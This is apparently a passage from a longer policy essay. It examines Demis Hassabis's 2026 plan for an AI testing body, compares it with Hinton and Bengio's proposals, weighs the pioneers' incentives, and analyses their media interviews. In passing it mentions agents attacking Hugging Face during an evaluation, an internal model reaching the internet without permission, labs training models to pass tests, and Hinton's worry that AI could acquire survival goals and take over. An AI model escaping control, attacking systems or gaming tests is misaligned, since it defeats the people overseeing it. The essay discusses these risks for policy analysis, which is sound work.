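In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body set up within months, and ideally operating "before year-end". He thought that within 18 months openly released models might have today's dangerous cyber abilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones. He had also seen what could happen without such a body when, in June, the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating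 their release with no established procedure, and Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

His warning about open models reveals a gap in the plan. Control over market access gives American regulators strong leverage over Google, OpenAI and foreign companies that want American customers, but little over a developer that gives its model away. If a foreign lab puts a model on the internet, a regulator can forbid American companies to sell it, but people who want to make a weapon can still download it.

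A second, more serious gap is that the tests take place before release, but some of the dangers Hassabis fears arise earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month were taking part in an evaluation, and the OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in September was internal. A lab could also use an unreleased model to build its successor, which is the closed loop that worries him most. The essay recommends good internal security and vetted staff, and the power to coordinate a slowdown could cover training. But the essay doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, on what evidence, or whether a lab could refuse.

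### Whether the companies would control their regulator

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and rival labs before he published his plan, and the reception was unusually warm. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The administration was divided, resisting anything like "an FDA for AI" in public while officials admitted in private that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

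The heads of the three labs agreed that outsiders should test frontier models, but they disagreed about who should oversee the testing. Amodei asked for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the day the agency opens. Altman preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and could deny them access to frontier models. He compared it to the IAEA, as Hassabis had compared his own proposed inspectorate the year before.

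One worry when companies ask for regulation is regulatory capture, where they write rules that only they can afford to follow. Google has the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, and a start-up doesn't. The Decoder thinks Hassabis avoids this charge by exempting every model below the frontier. The exemption protects most start-ups and universities, but a small company would lose it on catching up with Google, just when Google would most like to see that company delayed.

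Capture can also mean that the regulator becomes too close to the firms it regulates, and the exemption doesn't help with that. Industry would provide most of the money, and the labs would be consulted on the first tests. Hassabis proposes some defences. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, though in the essay he promises only that it would include independent experts. He also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, so that labs can't train their models to pass them. These are good ideas, and they matter more than whether the body is public or private. America's aviation regulator is a federal agency, and it still let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people.

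Some readers noticed that the plan was less international than his earlier ones. Kellerman, in *AI – Who Must Lead?*, called it "entirely American" and concluded that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. That conclusion seems right, but "entirely American" goes a little too far, because the essay presents the American body as the beginning of shared international standards. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, also expects the United States to go first. He said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation was urgent and that Europe would have to follow the American lead.

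This is a change from February 2025, when Hassabis said that rules had to be international to work. The change is probably sensible, because the American government alone could do a lot about the race between companies. But the race with China would remain, and American officials could cite it at any time as a reason to weaken the tests.

### What he said about regulation in October

Three months later, Hassabis seemed to take some of this back. In Chinese reports of his October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he warned against regulating AI before people understand it, but the reports differ on how strongly. 澎湃新闻 reports him saying that rushed legislation would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. In 程's version, he says it is completely wrong to regulate now what we do not yet fully understand.

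The milder version is more likely to be close to his meaning, since both reports are translations and it agrees with everything else he said that year. In the July essay he wanted voluntary tests first, and compulsory ones only after the tests had been shown to work. At Stanford he had already said that a rule written two years ago would be wrong today. The stronger version would contradict the essay, where he gave progress "outpacing our understanding of the technology" as a reason to start testing. He also told the newspaper that it isn't enough to talk about risks without offering workable solutions, so he probably wasn't abandoning his own.

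Even under the milder version, the compulsory stage may never come if regulation has to wait for understanding and understanding keeps falling further behind. The labs could always say, truthfully, that the tests were not yet robust. A fixed date would solve this. For example, Congress could make testing compulsory after a year unless it votes otherwise, and the body could keep improving the tests afterwards.

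Hassabis's claim that wrong regulation is worse than none is not obviously true either. A badly chosen test might delay a lab by a few weeks. A test that misses a dangerous model does more harm if people trust the result, but the lab might have released the same model without any test. His claim is more convincing for detailed rules about how to build AI, which his own plan wisely avoids, because they could lock in a bad method for years.

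### How Hinton and Bengio's demands differ

Hinton and Bengio also want governments to regulate the most powerful systems. Their most detailed joint proposal is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they and 23 colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. The statement they signed in October 2025 is much shorter and stricter.

| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
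|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound?** | Labs that release frontier models, at first only if they volunteer | Developers of the most capable models, by law | Anyone developing superintelligence |
| **May anyone halt development?** | The standards body may coordinate a slowdown | Governments should be ready to halt it if a system shows worrying abilities | Development is banned until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
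| **Who enforces?** | A body paid for mainly by industry, under federal oversight | National regulators, supported by international agreements | Not specified |

The two proposals differ in whom they bind mainly because the duty begins at different stages. The body Hassabis proposes would normally see a model when it was nearly ready for sale. The *Science* paper called for governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, so a lab might need permission before training one, even if it never intended to release it. Licensing development also has greater drawbacks, because a regulator has to judge a system that doesn't exist yet and may turn away harmless projects.

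Hassabis would encourage labs to spend enough on safety research. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, calls for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A fixed share is crude, since a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, but an auditor can check it, which isn't possible with a request to spend "enough".

The three proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof when it comes to halting development. Under Hassabis's plan, labs carry on until someone finds a danger serious enough to justify a slowdown. The October statement puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence. The *Science* paper falls in between, as it calls for developers to show that their plans are safe and for governments to have the power to stop them.

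On enforcement, Hinton and Bengio trust governments more than Hassabis does, and companies less. Hinton complained in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation, so a regulator funded by those companies would be unlikely to reassure him. Hassabis can reply that governments don't have enough people who understand the technology, and that a body with industry money could hire them. Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for years, shows that a government can recruit such people too. But it has relied on companies to give it access to their models, so a regulator needs legal power as well as expertise.

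The October statement has the opposite weakness. It would forbid the most dangerous work outright, but it names nobody to enforce the ban and no way to measure consensus or public support. Enforcing it would require people who can test powerful models and a government willing to act on the results. The body Hassabis proposes could do the testing, but for the ban to work, inspectors would have to visit labs while they were training a model, and the essay doesn't give them that right.

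## Speaking from inside a company and speaking after leaving one

Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio do not fit neatly into the common division between AI pioneers who build the technology and those who left the industry to warn about it. That division makes Hassabis look like a builder with something to sell, and Hinton and Bengio like independent critics. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. Bengio is a university professor who had no executive job to give up. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026 but did not leave it.

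A speaker's position can affect a warning by changing what they know about current systems, how freely they can talk, what money or career they have at stake, and what they lose by speaking. These factors can conflict. An engineer who is training an unreleased model may know more about it than anyone else but be the least free to describe it in public.

### How much a warning can tell a listener

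Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and then hears an expert call it dangerous. If the warning would damage the expert's own business, the expert might give it 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real but only 10 per cent when it isn't. The listener should then raise the estimate to 47 per cent. An expert who profits from sounding worried might give the same warning 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent when it isn't, in which case the listener should raise the estimate only to 13 per cent. This is why people take an admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it, more seriously than other testimony.

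Silence also offers little reassurance when employees expect to lose their jobs for speaking out. Perhaps only 10 per cent of them would warn about a real danger, and 1 per cent about an imaginary one. If one such employee says nothing, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should lower it only to about 9 per cent.

These percentages are invented and are based on the assumption that the expert can tell whether the danger is real. Hassabis and Hinton both say nobody knows what will happen. A warning that harms the speaker's own interests is good evidence that the speaker believes it, but a sincere expert can still be wrong.

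### Why Hinton left Google

Google bought Hinton's small company for $44 million in 2013, according to Fortune (2023), and he worked part-time at Google for the next ten years. When he left in May 2023, he immediately denied that he was doing so in protest. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He also told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. In a BBC interview relayed by TechPowerUp, he said he had "some good things" to say about Google, which he thought would be more credible now that he no longer worked there.

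A year later the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about the decision. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said he had left for several reasons. He was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway, and wanting to talk about the dangers was "another reason". *Geoffrey Hinton: Reflections on AI's Promise and Peril*, an unsigned summary of his June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, adds that he was making more mistakes when he programmed. It also reports that Google had encouraged his work on safety, but that he felt unable to criticise the company while it was paying him.

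By this account, Hinton held back because criticising his employer felt wrong, not because anyone at Google silenced him. Other people inside AI companies, including Hassabis, may do the same. So even if a company truthfully says that it lets its people speak, the public may not hear everything they think.

Geoffrey Hinton became afraid of AI while trying to work out how analogue computers could run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital computers have an advantage no brain can match. A developer can run many identical copies of a digital model, give each copy different data, and combine what they learn. The copies can exchange trillions of bits, while people have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which he said carry perhaps 100 bits each, according to The Singju Post's transcript of *The Diary of a CEO*. Early in 2023 he concluded that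 AI would overtake people sooner than he had thought, and other researchers who were also frightened encouraged him to go public.

This argument depends on how digital computers work, not on secret information, so it has not gone out of date in the three years since Hinton lost access to Google's systems. It is a good reason to expect machines to learn far more than any person can. But Hinton needs other arguments, such as the one about machines that acquire a goal of surviving, to show that they would turn against people.

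Hinton gave up little money by leaving, since he was about to retire. He probably found it harder to say that his life's work might do great harm. Fortune reported that he regretted the work because of how people might misuse it, and quoted him consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Hassabis uses a very similar premise in his case for continuing, but Hinton calls it an excuse. By October 2023, Hinton had told 60 Minutes that he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential benefits, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*.

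Hinton's independence does not make him a reliable forecaster. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images. He told Thompson he had been wrong, partly because medicine is slow to adopt new tools and partly because he had overestimated how fast AI would improve in the short term. While defending his view that chatbots already have subjective experiences, he also told Thompson that he was "always very happy" to hold a belief most people reject. Disagreeing with the majority is easier for someone who enjoys it, so Hinton's willingness to do so is weaker evidence than it would be from most people.

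### Bengio's ties to industry

Bengio has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993 and founded Mila, the AI research institute there. In 2016 he co-founded Element AI, which built AI tools for other businesses. The software firm ServiceNow agreed to buy it in 2020. He became an adviser to Microsoft in 2017, and Mila has taken money from companies, including Google. But he never ran a frontier lab, and he did not resign from a job when he began warning about AI.

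Yoshua Bengio gave up a research programme in 2023, when he turned his work towards safety after ChatGPT appeared. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over what he had spent his life on. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could check what other AI systems are about to do. Changing fields meant giving up some of the lead he had in his old field and admitting that the work there might be dangerous.

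Yoshua Bengio can probably speak more freely than Hassabis can, or than Hinton could at Google, because he has a secure university post and no employer with a model to sell. He has less access to unreleased systems than Hassabis, since he sees only what the labs choose to show him. He has partly made up for this by chairing the International AI Safety Report, for which about 100 experts reviewed published evidence with the backing of some 30 governments. The report gives readers a wider view than any one lab could, but it comes later.

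Bengio also has an interest, opposite to Google's. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, several of whom give because they are worried about AI, and it would find fundraising harder if they stopped worrying. This interest is small compared with Alphabet's, but the same scepticism should apply. One of the donors, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

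### Hassabis's change of post in August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, as he and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, a post the company created for him, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and was its chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab, including its research and the development of the Gemini models. He did not inherit Hassabis's title, and Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) describes him as a senior vice president who answers to Pichai.

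Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI his whole life and now felt it was "close at hand". He wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", as quoted in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). He had used almost the same words in his July essay. He also wanted to do more at Isomorphic, and told staff it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases such as cancer. Pichai said they had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis give his "full attention" to shaping the future of AGI.

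The press linked the change to trouble at Google. The most detailed account is a Reuters report published by ARY News, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). Google had planned to release the flagship version of its latest Gemini model in June but had not done so by August. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other well-known researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop. Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent.

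Reuters also described an older disagreement over Hassabis's priorities. Some people who had worked with him said he often put science ahead of making money, and three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies at Google denied he had neglected the business. A source told Reuters that senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells AI to companies, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected him to steer Gemini towards products.

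Alphabet did not explain what led to the changes or why they happened at the same time. The official and unofficial accounts could both be true, because a man who wants to think about AGI and a company that wants faster products can easily agree on a new job for him. Pichai's remark about long discussions makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but the late model and the approval at Google Cloud make it hard to believe that commercial pressure played no part.

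The other departures are a further reason to distrust the division into builders and leavers. Shazeer and Jumper left Google to work for its rivals. Dean, who left after 27 years, told the New York Times that being outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan. But he is still not independent of Google, because Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

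### Whether Hassabis is still a builder

Hassabis no longer decides from day to day what Google trains or when it releases a model. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports and would study AGI's effects on society. He is still much closer to the work than any outside critic. According to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), an ANI news report, Pichai said Hassabis would "stay closely connected" to Kavukcuoglu and the lab's teams. In his memo, Hassabis praised progress on Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released.

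Hassabis can still fairly be called a builder in the sense that he helps lead a company that is trying to make AGI, but he no longer runs a frontier lab. The press has been slow to notice. In December, 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) still called him Google DeepMind's chief executive.

His incentives have also changed a little. TIME (2025) pointed out that building AGI will take hundreds of billions of dollars, and while Hassabis ran the lab he needed Google to keep spending. Isomorphic uses specialised systems to design drugs, so a slower race to AGI would hurt it less than it would hurt the Gemini business. He could therefore call for a slowdown more easily than before, though Alphabet still employs him and owns a large part of what he has built.

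He has shown little sign of using this extra freedom. At Dublin's International AI Summit in October, he called that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported him saying that today's systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, but that worse incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. These remarks are blunter and more specific than those he made to 60 Minutes, mainly because he now had real incidents to discuss. The best-known one involved OpenAI's agents, so mentioning it did Google no harm. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported a more familiar message from the same event, that regulation had to be balanced against opportunity.

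In November he told Reid Hoffman that developers should isolate their agents, monitor their behavior, and prioritize tools that people can correct and stop, according to 新浪网. This is consistent with what he said as chief executive. His language had already become more urgent before he changed jobs. In June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. In July he published his call for "urgent action" and his plan for a standards body.

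His new position does not seem to have changed his tone, but comparing his statements from before and after August is a poor test of this. If he and Pichai had been discussing the new role for a long time, he may have written the July essay knowing he would soon hand over the lab. And the loyalty that kept Hinton quiet could affect a chair as much as a chief executive.

### When a warning also helps the company

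When the head of a lab says that AI could be catastrophic, he is making an admission against interest, because he gives customers, regulators and his own staff a reason to distrust his product. But the same statement can help the company. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to threaten civilisation is powerful enough to make a fortune. A warning can attract researchers who care about safety, and it supports the claim that a responsible company should get to AGI first. It can also lead to rules that cost a large company less than its smaller competitors.

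A warning can be both sincere and useful to the company, so asking about motive alone won't tell a listener much. A more informative question is whether Hassabis would say the same thing when it didn't help Google. Four kinds of evidence bear on that question.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What is known about Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| What he says in private | Someone who exaggerates for publicity will be calmer in private | He raised long-term dangers with Google's executives before the 2014 sale and bargained for limits on military use |
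| When he began to warn | Early warnings are less likely to be advertising for a product | He was warning the public in 2022, before ChatGPT's release |
| Whether he describes faults in his own company's models | Customers can ignore a remark about AI in general more easily than one about Gemini | His broadcast warnings are mostly about AI in general |
| Whether he asks for anything that would cost Google more than its rivals | A company gives nothing up relative to its competitors if a rule binds them all equally | His standards body would cover every frontier lab, and he would support a pause if everyone joined |

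The private conversations and the early date are good evidence that Hassabis is sincere, but they are not quite conclusive. DeepMind's early investors included Tallinn and Elon Musk, who were both worried about AI, and a founder who shared their concern may have found it easier to raise money from them. Still, a founder who raised these concerns only as marketing would be unlikely to demand limits on what the company's buyer could do with its technology.

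Hassabis names no specific faults and makes no burdensome requests, so his warnings go against the interest of the AI industry as a whole more than against Google's. A listener can believe him that AGI is dangerous and still learn very little from him about whether Google is handling the danger well. The best evidence on that would be internal records, such as a safety team's objections to a release and what the managers did about them. Records of Hassabis delaying a profitable model because of a risk unknown to the public would help his credibility more than any interview, while records of him overruling such objections would badly damage it.

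Hinton's statements need the same scrutiny. He had nothing obvious to gain from saying in 2023 that Google had acted responsibly, so his statement is useful evidence about the company he had known, though not about what Google has done since. In April 2025 he told CBS that he was disappointed in the company for going back on its promise about military uses. He had become more critical as Google's conduct changed, as one would hope of an independent witness.

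### What the pioneers say about one another

In July 2025 Hinton told the podcast *One Decision* that many people in big companies were playing down the risk in public. He made an exception for "people like Demis", who "really do understand the risks and really want to do something about it" (quoted in Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). Hinton is well placed to judge, because he worked at Google for most of the time it owned DeepMind and had left two years earlier. He called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "oligarchs" but did not use the word for Hassabis.

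The remark supports Hassabis's sincerity but not his plan, and Hinton did not say that Google was doing enough.

Hinton shares some of the builders' reasoning even though he no longer works at an AI company. In the same interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said there was no chance of stopping AI development because AI has too many good uses. The only hope, he said, was to find a way of making AI benevolent and then have "the people with the most resources" build powerful benevolent systems to control the malicious ones. That is close to Hassabis's argument that careful groups should be in front. Like Hassabis in his interview with Pelley, Hinton compared training an AI to bringing up a child, and he said the most important thing was to model good behaviour. He complained that developers instead train chatbots on everything they can find, including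 the diaries of serial killers.

Three months later Hinton signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind about whether anyone could stop it, or he may have thought a ban worth demanding even if unlikely. Either way, leaving Google did not lead him to a completely different analysis, though he is less hopeful than Hassabis and trusts the companies less.

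Hinton sees no comparable gap between himself and Bengio. Thompson suggested that Bengio thought AI potentially quite dangerous and Hinton thought it extremely dangerous. Hinton disagreed and said they had "very similar views about the dangers". Their different careers give their agreement some weight, but they have worked in the same field for decades and know each other's arguments well, so their views aren't entirely independent.

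Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, shows that an employer doesn't determine what a scientist thinks. LeCun dismissed the danger while working for Meta, which suited the company. Hinton explained their disagreement to Thompson in technical terms, saying that he thinks AI is already intelligent, while LeCun "thinks a cat's more intelligent". LeCun still doubted the danger after he left Meta at the end of 2025, although he left to start an AI company and so still has an interest in the outcome.

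Hassabis has been less direct about Hinton than Hinton has been about him. When he told Hannah Fry that he was "in the middle", he treated Hinton's view as one end of a range of opinion, without saying where Hinton goes wrong. Hassabis may agree that digital systems can learn far more than people, since his own plans for AGI depend on something like it. But he has not yet explained how people will be able to control a system that has learned so much more than they have, which he would have to do to answer Hinton.

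## How interviewers questioned Hassabis and the pioneers who warn

If interviewers ask Hinton about catastrophe and Hassabis about curing disease, audiences will think the two men disagree more than they do. Both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and both say nobody knows how large the risk is. The best way to check whether the questioning differs is to compare interviews with the same interviewer or format, and to look at the questions separately from the answers.

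Two pairs of interviews come close to that. Scott Pelley interviewed Hinton on 60 Minutes on 8 October 2023 and Hassabis on 20 April 2025, and both men gave filmed interviews to the Nobel Prize's website in Stockholm on 6 December 2024. In the counts below, a question is about danger if it concerns harm from AI, losing control of it or keeping it safe. Questions about whether machines are intelligent or conscious don't count, although some viewers will find them ominous.

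The 60 Minutes interviews are almost the same length, but they are 18 months apart. The Hinton segment, CBS's *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023), lasts 13 minutes and the Hassabis segment 14. Hinton had left Google five months before his interview and did not yet have a Nobel Prize. When Hassabis was interviewed, he had won his and was still running Google's AI lab.

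### Pelley and Hinton, October 2023

Pelley began by telling viewers that, whether AI "will save the world or end it", they had Hinton to thank. He said Hinton expected AI to do enormous good, "but, tonight, he has a warning". Captions of the original in Amara's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* confirm that CBS kept that line when it repeated the segment in 2024. Pelley first asked, "Does humanity know what it's doing?", and Hinton said no.

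The updated transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), contains 21 questions from Pelley to Hinton, if one counts a statement about machine learning that Hinton answered as a question. Seven of them, exactly a third, are about danger:

- what it means for AI systems to write and run their own computer code
- why people couldn't simply turn off a malevolent system
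- what the risks are
- what path forward would ensure safety
- why humanity can't afford to get this wrong
- whether "take over" means taking over from humanity
- why the systems would want to

The count rises to nine, or 43 per cent, if it includes the opening question and another about whether humans will become the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

The last five questions in the broadcast are all about danger, and three of them are follow-ups. Hinton said he could see no path that guarantees safety and that people could not risk a mistake. Pelley asked why not, and Hinton said the machines might take over. Pelley checked that he meant take over from humanity, then asked why they would want to. That was the right question, and Hinton didn't really answer it. He said he wasn't predicting a takeover and that it was "not clear we can stop them ever wanting to". He has given a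 reason elsewhere, that people will build a survival instinct into AI systems that have to defend themselves, but 60 Minutes viewers didn't hear it.

Pelley was easier on Hinton in other parts of the interview. He asked when Hinton had realised that he was right about neural networks and "most everyone else was wrong", and Hinton replied that he had always thought he was right. Hinton also said that AI systems have experiences in the same sense that people do, and a moment later that they were probably not conscious because they lacked self-awareness. Those two claims are hard to reconcile without much explanation, but Pelley did not ask for any and went on to ask whether the systems would become conscious in time.

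Two critics later supplied the missing objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI, wrote replies into the transcript as if he had been on a panel with Pelley and Hinton. A reader of Marcus's column thought the exchange about experience revealed "deep conceptual confusion". Downes then added replies to both Marcus and Hinton in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*

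Pelley missed a better chance when Hinton told him that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images. In 2016 Hinton had predicted that AI would be much better than clinicians at this by 2021. In the broadcast, Pelley next asked "The risks are what?" instead of raising the missed forecast. Knowing about it could have helped viewers judge the forecast Hinton had just made, that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us".

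Throughout the segment, CBS presented Hinton as a man worried about his own creation. Near the end, Pelley said Hinton reminded the 60 Minutes team of Robert Oppenheimer, who helped invent the atomic bomb and then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. The segment closed with Hinton saying "we just don't know."

### Pelley and Hassabis, April 2025

Pelley introduced Hassabis, by then a knight and a Nobel laureate, as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". In the opening that the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted, Pelley first asked whether AI was moving faster than Hassabis had imagined, a question that any head of a technology company would welcome.

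The questions put to Hassabis are harder to count than those put to Hinton, because the CBS News write-up gives Hassabis's answers but omits most of the questions. News reports include some of the missing ones. Besides the question about speed, Pelley asked when AGI would arrive, what 2030 would look like, whether DeepMind was working on a self-aware system, whether self-awareness was one of its goals, and whether AI could end disease. None of these six questions is about danger.

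The six surviving questions are a poor sample of the interview, because reporters tend to repeat the questions that got a surprising answer. Hassabis talked about bad actors and about keeping control, so Pelley very probably asked him something that led there. Comparing the six with Hinton's seven out of 21 therefore doesn't show that Pelley never asked about such risks.

The order of topics is a better basis for comparison. Video Highlight's *Artificial Intelligence in 2025*, an automatic summary of a set of 60 Minutes reports that includes the Hassabis segment, places the passage on danger late, after drug development and the end of disease. Danger also came late in Hinton's interview, but it remained the subject until the end. Hassabis's segment moved on to whether developers can teach morality to AI, and then to his hope for new philosophers.

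Pelley followed up on Hassabis's answer about self-awareness, according to 9to5Google, but none of the published accounts contains a similar follow-up on danger. When Hassabis raised competition between companies, the obvious question was what his own company had given up to reduce it. Pelley may have asked it, but CBS's write-up doesn't include an answer.

CBS called the Hinton video *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* and used *A tech CEO who may hold the cards of our future* for Hassabis. Hinton's headline is more alarming, but it is milder than what he told Pelley, even though CBS had introduced him as having a warning. The headline limits the risk to irresponsible development, while Hinton said he couldn't see a path that guarantees safety, which applies to careful developers too.

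### The Google segment of April 2023

Unlike Hinton in 2023, Hassabis had both a Nobel Prize and a company to run. An earlier 60 Minutes report helps to separate these two factors, because none of the Google executives interviewed for it had a Nobel Prize at the time. Pelley visited Google in April 2023 and interviewed Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, and others, including Hassabis.

In CBS News' transcript of that report, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pelley compares AI to fire, agriculture and electricity, and tells viewers that Pichai thinks it will be as good or as evil as human nature allows. He first asks Pichai, "Do you think society is prepared for what's coming?" Later he puts it to him that Google does not fully understand its chatbot and released it anyway. Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* describes competition among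 technology companies as pushing society into the future of AI "ready or not".

Pelley was therefore willing to open with an uncomfortable question for the head of an AI company, so running a company can't be the whole reason Hassabis got an easier start two years later. The Nobel Prize may have made a difference, and so may the date. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was less than six months old and many viewers were new to chatbots, but by 2025 they were used to them. Interviewers may also expect to argue about a product more with a businessman like Pichai than with a scientist like Hassabis.

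CBS had been generous to Google before the prize, too. A companion article, CBS News' *The AI revolution*, described a debate between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who predict doom, and placed Google "somewhere in the optimistic middle", introducing AI gradually so that civilisation could get used to it. This was CBS's own judgement rather than a quotation from an executive, and it is debatable, since Google had hurried its chatbot out after ChatGPT's success.

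PBS had presented Hassabis as optimistic before he won the Nobel Prize. Its *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024), a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, appeared less than two months before the prize, with a headline taken from the phrase "cautious optimism". The prize gave Pelley a grander introduction, but there is little sign that it changed the kind of story American broadcasters told about Hassabis.

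Hinton's experience that spring also counts against explaining interviewers' questions simply by their guests' jobs. CBS interviewed him in March 2023, while he was still working for Google and before he became known for his warnings. The interviewer told him that some people were worried AI could take off very quickly. Hinton, who had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons, went on to say it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. News articles repeated those two words for days, often without the context. So a Google employee could get a question about catastrophe, and his answer could help build the reputation that brought him more such questions.

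### The Nobel Prize interviews

The two interviews filmed in Stockholm are a closer match than those on 60 Minutes. The same organisation recorded them on the same day, when both guests were new laureates. Its website lists each question and its start time, which lets readers measure how long each man spent on danger. The shares below cover each interview up to the start of its last question.

| | Hinton | Hassabis |
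|---|---|---|
| Questions listed | 10 | 26 |
| Questions about risk or how soon AI will outsmart people | 2 | 1 |
| Position of the first such question | 4th | 21st |
| Time on these questions | 6 min 24 s | 1 min 5 s |
| Share of the interview | 41 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Time on the possibilities of AI | None | 1 min 31 s |

In their interviews on the Nobel Prize site, Hinton spent almost six times as long on danger as Hassabis did, but the interviewers were not responsible for most of the difference. They asked each man one general question about it. Hinton's was "What are the greatest risks posed by AI?", and that part of his interview lasts 5 minutes 51 seconds. Hassabis's was "What are your biggest concerns around AI?", and that part lasts 65 seconds. Hinton got only one extra question, about how much time people have before AI outsmarts them, which took 33 seconds.

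Hassabis spent 65 seconds on the risks, slightly longer than his average answer of 54 seconds. Hinton's answer about risk was much longer than his others, which averaged 72 seconds. If he had also dealt with the risks in 65 seconds, danger would have filled about 15 per cent of his interview instead of 41.

Some of Hinton's six minutes may be the result of persistent questioning, because an interviewer can ask several follow-up questions under a single heading. An editor can also cut a long answer short. The times are therefore a good measure of what viewers saw, but a weaker measure of what each man wanted to say.

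The questions to the two men were still unbalanced, in opposite directions. The interviewer asked Hassabis one question about danger and others about his computer games, his teachers, his spare time and his work-life balance. The interviewer didn't ask Hinton how AI could help people, although Hinton had told Pelley that in health care it was almost entirely going to do good. Someone who watched only the Stockholm interviews would think Hinton gloomier than he is.

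The contrast was sharper in Adam Smith's telephone calls for the same website in October 2024, when he asked Hinton about his fears but did not ask Hassabis about danger. Smith followed up by asking Hinton whether AI researchers could copy the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on limits to genetic engineering. Hinton thought that was a good model but expected AI to be much harder because it has many more practical uses than the things the biologists were trying to control.

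The question would have suited Hassabis even better, because he was running one of the labs that would have to agree to any such limits. Smith did ask him one awkward question, whether it mattered that a private company had done the research. Hassabis said no, as long as the work was rigorous, because modern science needs a lot of computers and the private sector can pay for them. That is a fair answer about protein structures, but it doesn't settle much about AGI, where the same company has to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Smith thanked him and ended the call. These were brief calls of congratulation, so nobody should expect a cross-examination, but Smith asked the laureate with less power over AI what should be done about it.

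### Interviewers who did press him

Billy Perrigo of TIME, who interviewed Hassabis in the same month as 60 Minutes, was much tougher on him. When he asked about the worst case, Hassabis answered in general terms, and Perrigo told him that he had not described one. Hassabis then gave only the example of toxins, but readers could see that he was unable or unwilling to describe AI escaping control.

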